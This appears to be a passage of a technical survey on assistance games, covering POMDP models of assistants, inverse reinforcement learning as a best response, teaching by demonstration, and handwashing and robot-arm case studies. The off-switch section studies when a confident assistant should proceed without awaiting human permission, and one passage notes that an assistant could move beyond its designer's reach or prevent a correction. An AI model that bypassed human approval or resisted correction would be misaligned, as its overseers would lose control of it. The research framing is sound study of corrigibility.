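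In one of Boutilier's examples, six outcomes form a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at 0.1 or less. The system does not know which pair she likes. For each neighbouring pair, one decision produces either outcome with equal probability. A safe decision produces a seventh outcome, which she values at about 0.75.

Suppose the system asks whether she likes the first outcome, and she truthfully answers yes. She then likes either the second or the sixth as well. Betting on the right pair would be worth about 0.95 and on the wrong one about 0.5, for an average of 0.725, so the safe decision, worth 0.75, is still better. A "no" helps even less. Since no single answer would change the decision, a myopic system assigns no value to any question and chooses the safe decision. A system that plans ahead takes into account that two answers can identify the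 pair and raise the value to 0.95. The weighted-average score above fails on problems like this because it leaves out the value of what questions reveal.

### Prompting people with dementia

A helper-action MDP has no penalty for wrong offers, which is reasonable when the offer is an open door, but spoken prompts can be more of a nuisance. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a POMDP that guides a person through washing her hands. The goal is known, but the system has to infer from a camera above the sink how far she has got, whether she is aware of what she is doing, how responsive she is to prompts and how severe her dementia is. The model has 207,360 states and 25 actions, which include waiting, prompts of varying detail and a call to a caregiver. The penalty for prompting is larger if the person is aware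 and could manage alone.

The human in this model responds to the assistant with fixed probabilities, which Hoey and colleagues set by hand from their knowledge of the task. In simulations where people behaved exactly as the model predicted, the policy did slightly better than a hand-written rule, but not significantly. With real users, it earned nearly 80% of the reward it earned in simulation, according to one rater's annotations, so the hand-made model was a fair approximation.

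Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) reported the clinical results in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*. Six people took part for eight weeks, alternating between phases with and without the system. For the five with moderate dementia, the average number of steps completed without a caregiver's help rose from 4.4 to 4.9 out of five. Interactions with the caregiver fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session. The study design explains part of that fall, because in the phases with COACH the caregiver left the room and mostly returned only when the system called her.

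About half of the prompts (152 of 299) came when the person had made no error. Participants ignored most prompts, and one told the system to "Shut up". Another regularly left out the soap and would use it only when a human caregiver reminded her. Wrong prompts therefore did have a downside for these users, who also did not always accept good ones.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applies the same idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The robot can observe the arm's position but not which object the person wants. For each possible object, a model of the user makes a sequence of joystick inputs exponentially less likely as its cost rises, and researchers can learn the cost function from demonstrations. The robot infers the goal only from the joystick inputs, because if it also used the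 arm's path, it would count its own movement towards a cup as evidence that the person wanted the cup.

Solving this POMDP exactly is intractable, so the robot uses hindsight optimization, the same weighted average that Fern and colleagues used. The robot never acts just to gather information. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the user provides input all the time anyway and would probably be frustrated by a robot that tested her.

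The main benefit is that the robot can help before it knows the goal, by moving towards several objects at once. The usual alternative is to wait until one goal is likely enough and then assist with that one. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports a later feeding experiment in which a system that waited in this way assisted only 31% of the time. Users preferred the POMDP method for feeding. In the 2015 study, where users grasped objects, the POMDP method made them faster and reduced their joystick input, but opinions were divided because some wanted more control.

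### What a fixed human leaves out

The main practical advantage of treating the human as fixed is that designers can estimate her policy from demonstrations, click logs or a few sessions with her. The estimate can include habits that no theory of rational behaviour would predict. If the policy is uncertain, designers can add its unknown parameters to the hidden state, as the handwashing system does with responsiveness. This leads to the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Because a single decision-maker is optimizing against a known process, there is no need to work out what the human expects the assistant to expect of her.

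In these models, the human can't adapt her behaviour to the fact that the assistant is learning. In the cooking game, she signals that she wants a sandwich by waiting. A modeller could write this habit into π, and the assistant would then interpret it correctly. But the model gives her no reason to wait, and it can't predict that she would stop waiting once the robot knew. She also couldn't devise a code for the game with two buttons and four goals, because solving the model produces a policy only for the assistant.

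A fitted policy also describes how people behaved with the assistant they had when the data were collected. In the door-opening game, some players kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. If a new assistant leads the flexible players to behave differently, the fitted policy will be wrong until enough new data arrive.

The researchers acknowledged this limitation. Fern and Tadepalli wrote that a human who is "agnostic about the assistant" may be unrealistic, and they suggested letting her collaborate and communicate. Javdani and colleagues pointed out that their assumption puts the whole burden of inferring the goal on the robot. They cited work by Nikolaidis and colleagues in which users adapt to the robot, an approach that is more general but intractable for continuous movements. Boutilier mentioned the possibility that a system pursues its own profit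 and the user conceals her preferences to protect herself. All of these extensions make the human more of a strategic player.

Even when the user and the robot arm want the same thing, the robot can miss what the user is trying to communicate. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the user steers in a wide arc to the left to show that she wants the left one. The robot will probably infer this, because the detour would be even more wasteful if she wanted the right one. But if she wiggles the joystick twice to mean "left", the movement is equally wasteful for both cups, so the robot learns nothing from it.

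## The assistant's problem when the human's policy is fixed: POMDPs and Bayes-adaptive MDPs

Inserting a model of the human's policy into an assistance game leaves the assistant as the only decision-maker. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, named the pair (M, π^H) an "assistance problem", where M is the game and π^H is the human's policy. A solution, as restated in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), is an assistant policy π^R that maximizes the expected reward J(π^H, π^R) for the given π^H. Game theorists call this a best response to π^H. Shah and colleagues showed that finding one amounts to solving a POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the assistance POMDP.

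### From the game to a POMDP

Take a CIRL game with simultaneous moves, and let π^H(a^H | s, θ) be the probability that H takes action a^H in state s if her reward parameter is θ. R's problem then has these parts:

- The hidden state is (s, θ). R sees s, so only θ is really hidden.
- The actions are R's own actions a^R.
- The observation after each step is H's action a^H, along with the new state s′.
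- The probability of seeing a^H and moving to s′ is π^H(a^H | s, θ) T(s, a^H, a^R, s′), and θ never changes.
- The reward is the average of R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) over H's possible actions, weighted by π^H(a^H | s, θ).
- The starting belief is the distribution of θ given s₀, which follows from P₀.

Bayes' rule multiplies R's old belief b(θ) by the probability of what R has just seen, which is π^H(a^H | s, θ) T(s, a^H, a^R, s′). The factor T is the same for every θ, so it cancels when R rescales the new belief to add up to 1. This leaves

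b′(θ) = π^H(a^H | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π^H(a^H | s, θ′) b(θ′)

where the sum runs over all possible values θ′. All the evidence about θ comes from the human's actions, and her policy is the likelihood function. (In a hidden-goal MDP, T can depend on the goal, so it doesn't cancel and the new state can be evidence too.)

In the cooking game, suppose H starts with bread 60% of the time if she wants a sandwich and 20% of the time if she wants soup. If R sees her start with bread, its belief in "sandwich" rises from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

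In the standard definition of a POMDP, the observation depends on the new state, but here the observation is H's action, which she chose in the old state. Malik and colleagues avoid this problem by writing a single joint probability for s′ and a^H, as in the list above. Another way is to record H's last action in the state.

A fixed policy may still depend on the history. For example, H may lose patience after R has made three mistakes, and the modeller can handle this by adding the history to the state. H may react to anything R has done, because the reduction only requires that the function π^H stay the same whichever policy R adopts.

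Authors don't always distinguish the assistance game from the assistance problem. Turner and colleagues introduce an assistance game as "a POMDP with common knowledge of prior uncertainty about the reward function". Strictly, this describes the assistance problem, because the game becomes a POMDP for the assistant only once π^H is fixed, though their formal definition of a solution does include π^H.

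### Orders, help and late instructions

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation defines two POMDPs of this kind, which differ in what the human can do. In a supervision-POMDP, H's actions don't affect the world. She sees the state and tells R which action she would like it to take, and R decides whether to obey.

If H's orders are always optimal, R can do no better than follow them, but if she makes mistakes, R can do better by inferring θ from all her orders so far. Suppose the same one of two actions is always right, and each order names it with probability 0.9, independently of the others. At the third step, a robot that obeys the latest order is right 90% of the time, while one that follows the majority of the three orders is right 97.2% of the time.

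Hadfield-Menell measured this advantage in simulations with the exp(βQ) model of the human. When H's orders were very noisy, R learned slowly but eventually did much better than an obedient robot would have. When her orders were nearly optimal, R learned faster but could improve on them only a little.

In an assistance-POMDP, H's actions also change the world. At each step, H acts in state s and moves the world to an intermediate state s′, and R then acts after seeing both her action and s′. The printed tuple differs slightly from this description because its observations contain s and a^H but not s′. If H's action has a random effect, s and a^H don't determine s′, so a careful statement should list s′ among the observations.

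Turner and colleagues study a special case in which H is silent until some random time and then reveals θ completely. They compare it to a restaurant that has no customers yet and should prepare for the range of orders it might get. R's belief changes at most once, from the prior to certainty, which makes the problem much easier than a general POMDP. If H reveals θ with probability p at each step, the best policy before then is an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and the reward

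(1 − p) E[R(s; θ)] + p E[V_θ(s)]

Here V_θ(s) is the value of acting optimally from s when R knows θ, and both averages are over the prior. In this model the reward depends only on s and θ. The first term favors states that are good on average, and the second favors states from which R could serve many goals.

The human policy in this model is quite restrictive, because R's actions don't affect when H speaks. Turner and colleagues warn that a real assistant could move out of its designer's reach or prevent a correction. To represent this, the modeller would have to let the probability of a correction depend on the state.

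### Planning over states and beliefs

Since R sees s and can compute its belief about θ, it can treat the pair (s, b) as the state of an MDP. The value of the best assistant policy satisfies

V(s, b) = max Σ b(θ) π^H(a^H | s, θ) [R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γ Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) V(s′, b′)]

The maximum is over R's actions, the outer sum is over θ and a^H, and the inner sum is over s′. The new belief b′ comes from updating on a^H by Bayes' rule. An action can therefore be worthwhile for its immediate reward, for the state it leads to, or for what H's later choices in that state will reveal about θ.

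This equation is hard to solve. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, there are about 10^400 possible houses, so R can't store a probability for each. The researchers trained assistants with a fixed model of the human, which they had fitted to imitate people, and tested them on 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses. Without an assistant, the human model placed or broke about 200 blocks per episode and completed 71% of the house.

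PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns by trial and error, produced an assistant that contributed nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think an assistant that isn't given the plan mostly places wrong blocks at first, so it learns to build little or nothing. Their best modified version of PPO built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, which learns to predict the human's actions and the rewards and uses these predictions to search ahead, built 27%. It also reduced the number of actions the human model took to 158 and raised completion to 80%.

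### Bayes-adaptive MDPs

Planning over pairs of state and belief is older than assistance games. Duff's 2002 dissertation *Optimal Learning* developed algorithms for the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which a learner has to act well in an MDP whose parameters, usually the transition probabilities, it doesn't know. The learner starts with a prior over these parameters. The state of the enlarged problem, sometimes called a hyperstate, consists of the physical state and the learner's current belief.

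Learners often store the belief as a table of counts, with one count for each combination of state, action and next state. The counts start with a few imaginary observations that represent the prior, and the learner adds 1 to the matching count each time it sees a transition. The predicted probability of a next state is its share of the counts for that state and action.

For example, a robot has to deliver two parcels, each worth 1 if it arrives. The old route works 52% of the time. The new route has an unknown success rate, with a prior equivalent to having seen one success and one failure, so the robot's first estimate is 1/2. Using the old route twice is worth 1.04. If the robot tries the new route first and succeeds, its estimate rises to 2/3 and it should use that route again. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and it should switch to the old one. This plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3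 + 0.5 × 0.52, or about 1.09. The new route is the better first choice, even though it is less likely to work, because the robot can use the result to choose the route for the second parcel.

The assistant's problem has the same structure as a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The unknown parameter stays constant, the belief is part of the state, and the value of information equals the later reward it adds.

In the standard Bayes-adaptive MDP, the learner knows the reward function and has to learn the dynamics, whereas an assistant knows the dynamics T and has to learn the reward. Researchers also apply the Bayes-adaptive approach to unknown rewards, but the learner then normally sees a sample of the reward after it acts. An assistant doesn't, and can learn about the reward only from how the human acts.

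The assistant can still explore, but only by creating situations in which the human's choice is informative. If two cups stand side by side, R learns little from H's reach about which one she wants. R can move them to opposite ends of the table, which is worth doing if the expected improvement in its later help exceeds the reward lost by moving them.

We can write the assistant's problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP in a broad sense, provided that the model includes π^H and doesn't let the assistant observe the reward. If the state records H's last action, θ affects how the state changes, so θ is an unknown parameter of the dynamics as well as the reward.

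The reliance on π^H also limits what R can learn from more data, as in inverse reinforcement learning. If two values of θ lead H to act the same way in every state, R can never tell them apart, even if the best way to help differs between them.

### Whether to wait or act

Suppose H wants either the red cup or the blue one, with equal probability. R can hand her a cup, which ends the game and gives a reward of 1 if it is the one she wants and −1 if it is not. R can also wait once before handing her a cup, which gives a reward of −0.1 and lets R see which cup H leans towards. She leans towards the one she wants 90% of the time. There is no discounting.

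If R acts at once, it is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0. If it waits and sees her lean towards the red cup, its belief in "red" rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Handing over the red cup then has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the same holds for the blue cup if she leans towards blue. Subtracting the 0.1 penalty for waiting leaves 0.7, so R should wait.

If H leans at random, R learns nothing from her movement, so waiting is worth −0.1 and R should act at once. The world, the rewards and the prior are the same in both cases, so the best assistant policy depends on the human policy the designer assumes. If H leans towards the right cup with probability q, waiting is worth |2q − 1| − 0.1. R should wait when q is above 0.55 or below 0.45, because a person who reliably leans the wrong way is as informative as one who reliably leans the right way, as long as R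 knows this about her.

The following table shows what happens when an assistant assumes that H is 90% accurate, and therefore waits and follows the lean, but H doesn't match that assumption.

| How often H leans the right way | Best policy for R | Value of the best policy | Value if R assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wait, then follow her | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50% | Act at once | 0 | −0.1 |
| 10% | Wait, then do the opposite | 0.7 | −0.9 |

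The assistant's best policy here is best only for that particular human. If she leans at random, the most the assistant can earn is 0, although the two together could earn 0.9 if she always leaned the right way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a stricter standard for repeated games, called assistance regret, which compares the reward with that of the best joint policies in hindsight.

The calculation changes if R can wait as often as it likes and H's movements are independent given her goal. After one observation, R's belief is 0.9 and acting is worth 0.8. Waiting exactly once more would be worth only 0.7. But the second wait is worthwhile because R can keep waiting if the second movement contradicts the first and returns R's belief to its starting value. As in the tiger problem, the optimal policy is to wait until H has moved towards one cup two more times than towards the other. This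 policy raises the value of the game from 0.70 to about 0.73.

### Waiting for permission

Hadfield-Menell uses an assistance-POMDP to study a related choice, in which the human can switch the robot off. R is considering an action with an unknown value θ for H. It can take the action, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for H to allow or stop it. If H always allows the action when θ is positive and stops it when θ is negative, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if R thinks θ could be either positive or negative.

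If H is fallible, the answer depends on how sure R is. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and H makes the right decision 90% of the time. Going ahead is worth 2p − 1, and waiting is worth 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1. R should therefore wait if p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If R is 95% sure that the action is good, it should go ahead without asking, because H's mistakes would do more harm than R's own.

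Hadfield-Menell derived a general formula for the case in which R's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² E[π′(θ)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π(θ) is the probability that H allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that H's decision differs from what R would have done by itself. The first term is large if R is uncertain and H's decisions respond strongly to θ. The second is the cost of being overruled by someone whose decisions have nothing to do with θ. Hadfield-Menell's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure of what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer her an off switch.

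### When the model of the human is wrong

A designer can get π^H wrong in ways that more observations won't fix. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who chose repeatedly among options and had to learn which they liked best. Assistance based on the correct model of how they learned improved the results for most types of learner. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option and only occasionally chose wrongly could produce worse results than having no assistant.

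A related failure occurs in supervision-POMDPs when R's model leaves out a feature of the world that H cares about. Hadfield-Menell shows that R then keeps choosing suboptimal actions with positive probability, however many orders it has seen. In these cases, R applies Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong likelihood. Adding uncertainty about π^H to the hidden state, as the handwashing system does, doesn't help if no candidate policy is close to H's actual policy.

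### When the human responds to the assistant's policy

An accurate model of the human can become inaccurate when R changes its policy. Malik and colleagues explain this with the cooking game. If H anticipates how R will respond, the probability of her next action depends on the recipe, the food already prepared, and R's conditional plan. This plan specifies R's current action and what it will do after each action H could take. For example, R might plan to prepare meat now, then bread if H prepares bread, and tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes.

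This is different from a human with a memory, because the modeller can add R's past actions to the state. R's plan for the future can't be an input to the problem, since solving the POMDP is supposed to produce it.

Suppose H again wants the red or the blue cup, but now she has a single button, and pressing it reduces the reward by 0.2. She knows R's plan and chooses the best response to it.

| R's plan | When H presses | R's belief in "red" if she doesn't press |
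|---|---|---|
| Red if she presses, otherwise blue | If she wants red | 0 |
| Blue if she presses, otherwise red | If she wants blue | 1 |
| Red, whatever she does | Never | 0.5 |

The state is the same in all three rows and H has done nothing, but the correct belief differs from row to row. An ordinary POMDP needs one observation function that applies to every policy under consideration, and no single function fits all three rows. The full game can still be reduced to a problem for one decision-maker, but that decision-maker must choose the human's policy along with the assistant's.

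## Inverse reinforcement learning as one policy pair in the game

Training a robot with IRL usually has two stages. A person demonstrates a task, and the robot then does it alone, using the reward function it inferred from the demonstration. Both stages fit into one assistance game, where IRL is the robot's half of a policy pair in which the human demonstrates as if nobody were learning from her and the robot interprets her behaviour on that assumption. Some other policy pairs achieve higher reward.

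### A game with two phases

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an apprenticeship game as a turn-based CIRL game with a learning phase, in which H and R take turns, and a deployment phase, in which R acts alone. The name comes from apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example to motivate it. A good driver balances speed, distance from other cars, pedestrian safety and much else, but could hardly put a number on each, so it is easier to show a learner how to drive.

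Rewards from both phases count towards the same total. H's actions in the learning phase therefore affect that total both through the reward they earn directly and through what R learns from them.

In the office-supplies example, each phase consists of one action. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ uniform between 0 and 1. H makes two items. R sees the items but not θ, then makes a much larger batch. There is no discounting, so the total reward is the value of everything H and R make.

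| | Only staples | Some of each | Only paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H makes | 2 staples, worth 2(1 − θ) | 1 of each, worth 1 | 2 paperclips, worth 2θ |
| R makes | 90 staples, worth 90(1 − θ) | 50 of each, worth 50 | 90 paperclips, worth 90θ |

### Planning for the average reward

It is easiest to start with the deployment phase. H no longer acts, R doesn't see the reward, and the transitions don't depend on θ. Nothing that happens can change R's belief b(θ), so R gains nothing by looking for information. If R follows some policy π, its expected reward is

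Σ b(θ) E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t; θ)] = E[Σ γ^t R̄(s_t, a_t)]

where R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) is the average reward function under R's belief. The two sides are equal because π leads to the same states and actions, with the same probabilities, whatever θ is. R should therefore work out R̄ and find an optimal policy for the ordinary MDP with that reward. This is much easier than solving a POMDP.

Ramachandran and Amir prove this result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by writing the value of each state under a fixed policy as a linear function of the rewards, so that the expected value equals the value under the expected rewards. They state the theorem for several ways of combining the losses in different states, but their proof only works for sums of losses. A sum is enough for an apprenticeship game, because the expected reward from a random starting state is a weighted sum over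 states.

Suppose H makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If R sees two staples, its belief about θ is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average, the mixed batch 50, and ninety paperclips 15, so R should make ninety staples.

The 2016 paper states the theorem in terms of the mean θ rather than the mean reward function. The two versions agree if the reward is linear in θ, as it is here, but not in general. In the cooking game, the mean of the recipes (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 2) is one unit of meat, one and a half of bread and one of tomatoes, which matches neither recipe. The mean reward function correctly gives 1/2 for a sandwich and 1/2 for soup. The theorem should therefore be stated in terms of the mean reward function.

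The theorem also assumes that H gives R no further information during deployment. If she could still correct R, its belief about the reward could change, and it might do better by choosing actions that let it pursue different rewards later.

### IRL as a best response

In the learning phase, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who follows the expert demonstration policy, π^E. She maximizes reward and ignores the effect of her actions on R's belief. Their formal definition has her maximize the immediate reward on each turn. This works if she acts only once, but in a longer demonstration she would never walk to the cupboard to get the coffee, because walking earns no reward. In such cases, the definition should use the demonstration's total reward.

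If R knows that H follows this policy, its best response is:

1. For each θ, work out how likely an expert with that θ would be to act as H did.
2. Update the belief about θ by Bayes' rule.
3. Average the reward function over the new belief.
4. Find an optimal policy for the average reward.

The first two steps are Bayesian IRL, and the last two are planning. IRL followed by planning is therefore a best response, but only to a human who behaves as the IRL algorithm assumes. Different algorithms make different assumptions about how she behaves.

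Max-margin methods, such as the one in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that H acts optimally. Among the reward functions that fit H's behaviour, they choose the one under which H's policy outperforms other policies by the largest margin. In the game, R can use this assumption to rule out values of θ. Choosing one of the remaining values by its margin only approximates a best response, which would average over all of them.

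Abbeel and Ng assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. Their algorithm keeps a list of policies and looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy on the list by as wide a margin as possible. It computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is at most ε. A suitable random mixture of the listed policies has nearly the same expected feature totals as the expert. If R follows this mixture, its performance is within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are.

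This guarantee doesn't require the expert to be optimal or R to find the true reward. But it is relative to the expert, whereas a best response maximizes average reward under a prior. This matters when R's abilities differ from H's. In the office-supplies game, R can't match H's output of two items, and doing so would waste its greater capacity.

Ramachandran and Amir model H's noisy choices of actions with exp(βQ) and assume that H's policy doesn't change in response to earlier events, which excludes a teacher who moves on once R has understood. They also show that the original IRL algorithm for a fully known, optimal policy is equivalent to choosing the most probable reward function under a prior that favors rewards near zero.

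*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models noisy choices of whole paths rather than of single actions. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, at least when transitions are deterministic. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch of road, the path model gives each route probability 1/3. In the action model, the driver first chooses between two roads with equal probability, so the separate route has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

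Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who drove over 100,000 miles. The path model's predictions covered 78.8% of the distance along the drivers' actual routes, and the action model's covered 77.3%, a small but statistically significant difference. The drivers were doing their jobs and had no reason to teach anyone, so these data suit the assumption of expert demonstrations well.

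Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most of these algorithms amount to choosing the most probable reward function under different priors and models of the demonstrator. They also argue that this choice is better than the mean reward function. In one of their examples, five states form a chain, and the expert always tries to move right, towards a large reward. The mean reward function under the exp(βQ) model makes it optimal to stay at the left end, even though the data include the expert's actions in all five states.

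This is consistent with the mean-reward theorem. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so if R were certain that H acts optimally, the mean of its belief would also lie in that set. The mean can fall outside the set only because R allows for mistakes by H. If H does make mistakes at the rate R assumes, R is sometimes right to disagree with her. But if she is a perfect expert, the error comes from R's model of her, not from averaging the reward functions.

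In Choi and Kim's simulations, the most probable reward led to better policies than the mean reward in all four grid worlds where they ran both methods with the correct prior. However, they could only approximate the mean by random sampling, and the simulated expert didn't make the mistakes that the model allowed for.

### Solving the office-supplies game

Suppose first that R ignores what H makes. The mean of θ is 1/2, so 90 of one kind would be worth 45 on average. R therefore makes the mixed batch, which is worth 50. H makes two of the item she prefers. The more valuable item is worth 3/4 on average, so her two are worth 1.5, and the expected total is 51.5.

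Now suppose H follows the expert demonstration policy and R responds with IRL and planning. H makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is optimal only if θ is 1/2, when all her options are worth 1. If R sees two staples, its belief is uniform between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. R therefore makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 67.5. By the same reasoning, R makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. In either case, H and R together make 92 of the item H prefers, for an expected total of 92 × 3/4 = 69. If R sees one of each, it infers that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each.

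Would H do better to change her policy, given how R responds? Her choice now determines the whole output:

- Two staples lead to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51.
- Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

H is indifferent between two staples and one of each when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. Likewise, she is indifferent between two paperclips and one of each when θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between these thresholds.

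For example, if θ is 0.49, H slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, and R would add 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If H instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but R makes the mixed batch and the total is 51. She gives up 0.02 in the demonstration to gain 4.1 in deployment.

R has no reason to change its policy in response. When it sees two staples, the mean of θ is now about 0.22, so staples are an even better choice than before. When it sees one of each, the mean is 1/2 and the mixed batch is best. The two policies are best responses to each other and jointly optimal, though the game has other equilibria.

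The improvement over expert demonstrations is largest at θ = 1/2, where the total rises from 46 to 51. It falls linearly to zero at each threshold, so it averages 2.5 between them. The probability that θ lies between the thresholds is 10/92, so the expected improvement is 2.5 × 10/92, or about 0.27.

If R knew θ, H could always make the items she prefers, and R would make the mixed batch whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9. The resulting reward is an upper limit on what any policy pair can achieve.

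| Policies | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| R ignores what H makes | 51.5 |
| Expert demonstrations, then IRL and planning | 69 |
| Jointly optimal pair | about 69.27 |
| R knows θ | about 69.28 |

### What the example proves

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that, in some apprenticeship games, br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E, where br means "best response". If R responds optimally to expert demonstrations, H may do better by demonstrating differently. Pairing expert demonstrations with IRL is therefore not always an equilibrium, and so not always optimal.

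The proof has a small gap. An expert makes one paperclip and one staple only if θ is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero, so R's response to that choice doesn't affect its expected reward. R could respond with 90 staples and still be playing a best response to π^E. The proof works only if R responds as IRL would, by inferring that θ is 1/2.

The gap closes if H is slightly noisy, because she then makes every choice with positive probability. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell states the theorem for the exp(βQ) model, although the proof still uses the strict expert. Working through the payoffs for the noisy model shows that, if β is above about 0.34, R's only best response is the one described above, which is to make staples if H makes staples, paperclips if she makes paperclips and a mixed batch if she makes one of each. H's best response then has the same thresholds, 41/92 and 51/92.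 If β is lower, her choice is such weak evidence that R should make the mixed batch whatever she does.

Teaching adds about 0.4% to the total in this example. Learning from ordinary expert demonstrations raises the expected total by 17.5 compared with ignoring H, and teaching raises it by another 0.27. Only the 11% of people whose θ lies between the thresholds benefit from teaching, by about 5% on average.

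The gain depends on the payoffs. If R could make 65 of each instead of 50, the same calculation would give a gain of about 4.35, or 6%. If R couldn't make a mixed batch, it would only need to know which item H prefers, which an expert demonstration reveals, so the gain would be zero. The theorem shows that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not how often or by how much.

In this game, the players reach the optimum after each has adjusted to the other once. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee for their repeated game. Under their algorithms, H and R learn separately and, in the long run, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would have earned. In the office-supplies game, 63% of the optimum is about 44, which is less than the two earn when R ignores H.

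### Teaching a simulated robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a grid experiment with a simulated human and robot to test whether teaching helps more in a larger problem. In the learning phase, the human steered the robot along a path from the middle of the grid. In the deployment phase, the robot started from a random square and moved by itself.

The reward of a square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each of which depended on the distance from a known point. The weights made up θ, and each was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL to estimate the weights and then maximized the estimated reward. (It planned for a single estimate and not for its average reward, so it only approximated a best response.)

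The simulated human either gave an expert demonstration or an instructive one. Finding the most instructive path exactly would have required solving a POMDP, so the researchers used an approximation. They first computed φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect to see on average from a person with the true θ. The human then chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the path's own feature totals. The first term is the reward of the path. The second is a penalty for differing from the totals the robot expects, and η sets how much this matters compared with the reward. The approximation works because the robot's IRL algorithm looks for weights that reproduce the feature totals it has observed.

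In an example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive path visited both areas, and the robot's estimate was much closer to the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions for each number of features. They used three measures, and lower is better on each. Regret is the reward the robot lost in deployment because it didn't know θ. KL divergence measures how much the paths predicted by the estimated reward differ from those predicted by the true one. The third is the distance between the estimated and true rewards.

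| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and the differences were highly significant. With 10 features, they cut regret by almost three quarters, although the estimated reward was only slightly closer to the true one. The robot evidently learned enough to act well without learning the whole reward function.

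These gains are far larger than in the office-supplies game, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Regret here covers only the deployment phase, so it leaves out any reward the human gave up while teaching. The simulated human also knew which algorithm the robot used and could calculate what the robot would expect, which real users can't normally do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot expected the instructive human to be, which corresponds to β in the noisy models and is called λ in the 2016 paper. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. If the robot assumes that she acts at random, it learns nothing from her. If it assumes that she is perfectly rational, many different reward functions predict the same path, so she can't show the robot which one is hers. If it allows for some noise, more paths give it information about her reward function.

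### How people demonstrate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help a robot learn quickly, even if this earns less reward. They programmed the simulated human to teach, so their simulations can't test this prediction. Ho, Littman and colleagues studied the question with real people in *Showing versus Doing* (2016).

In their first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some were paid for reaching the goal. Others were paid according to how well a partner, who didn't know the goal, did after seeing their moves. A person could reach the upper right corner by going right first or up first. Another possible goal was in the lower right corner, so going up first made the intention clearer. For two of the goals, people paid for their partner's performance chose the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials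 on average, compared with 1.05 for people paid for reaching the goal. They chose it more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

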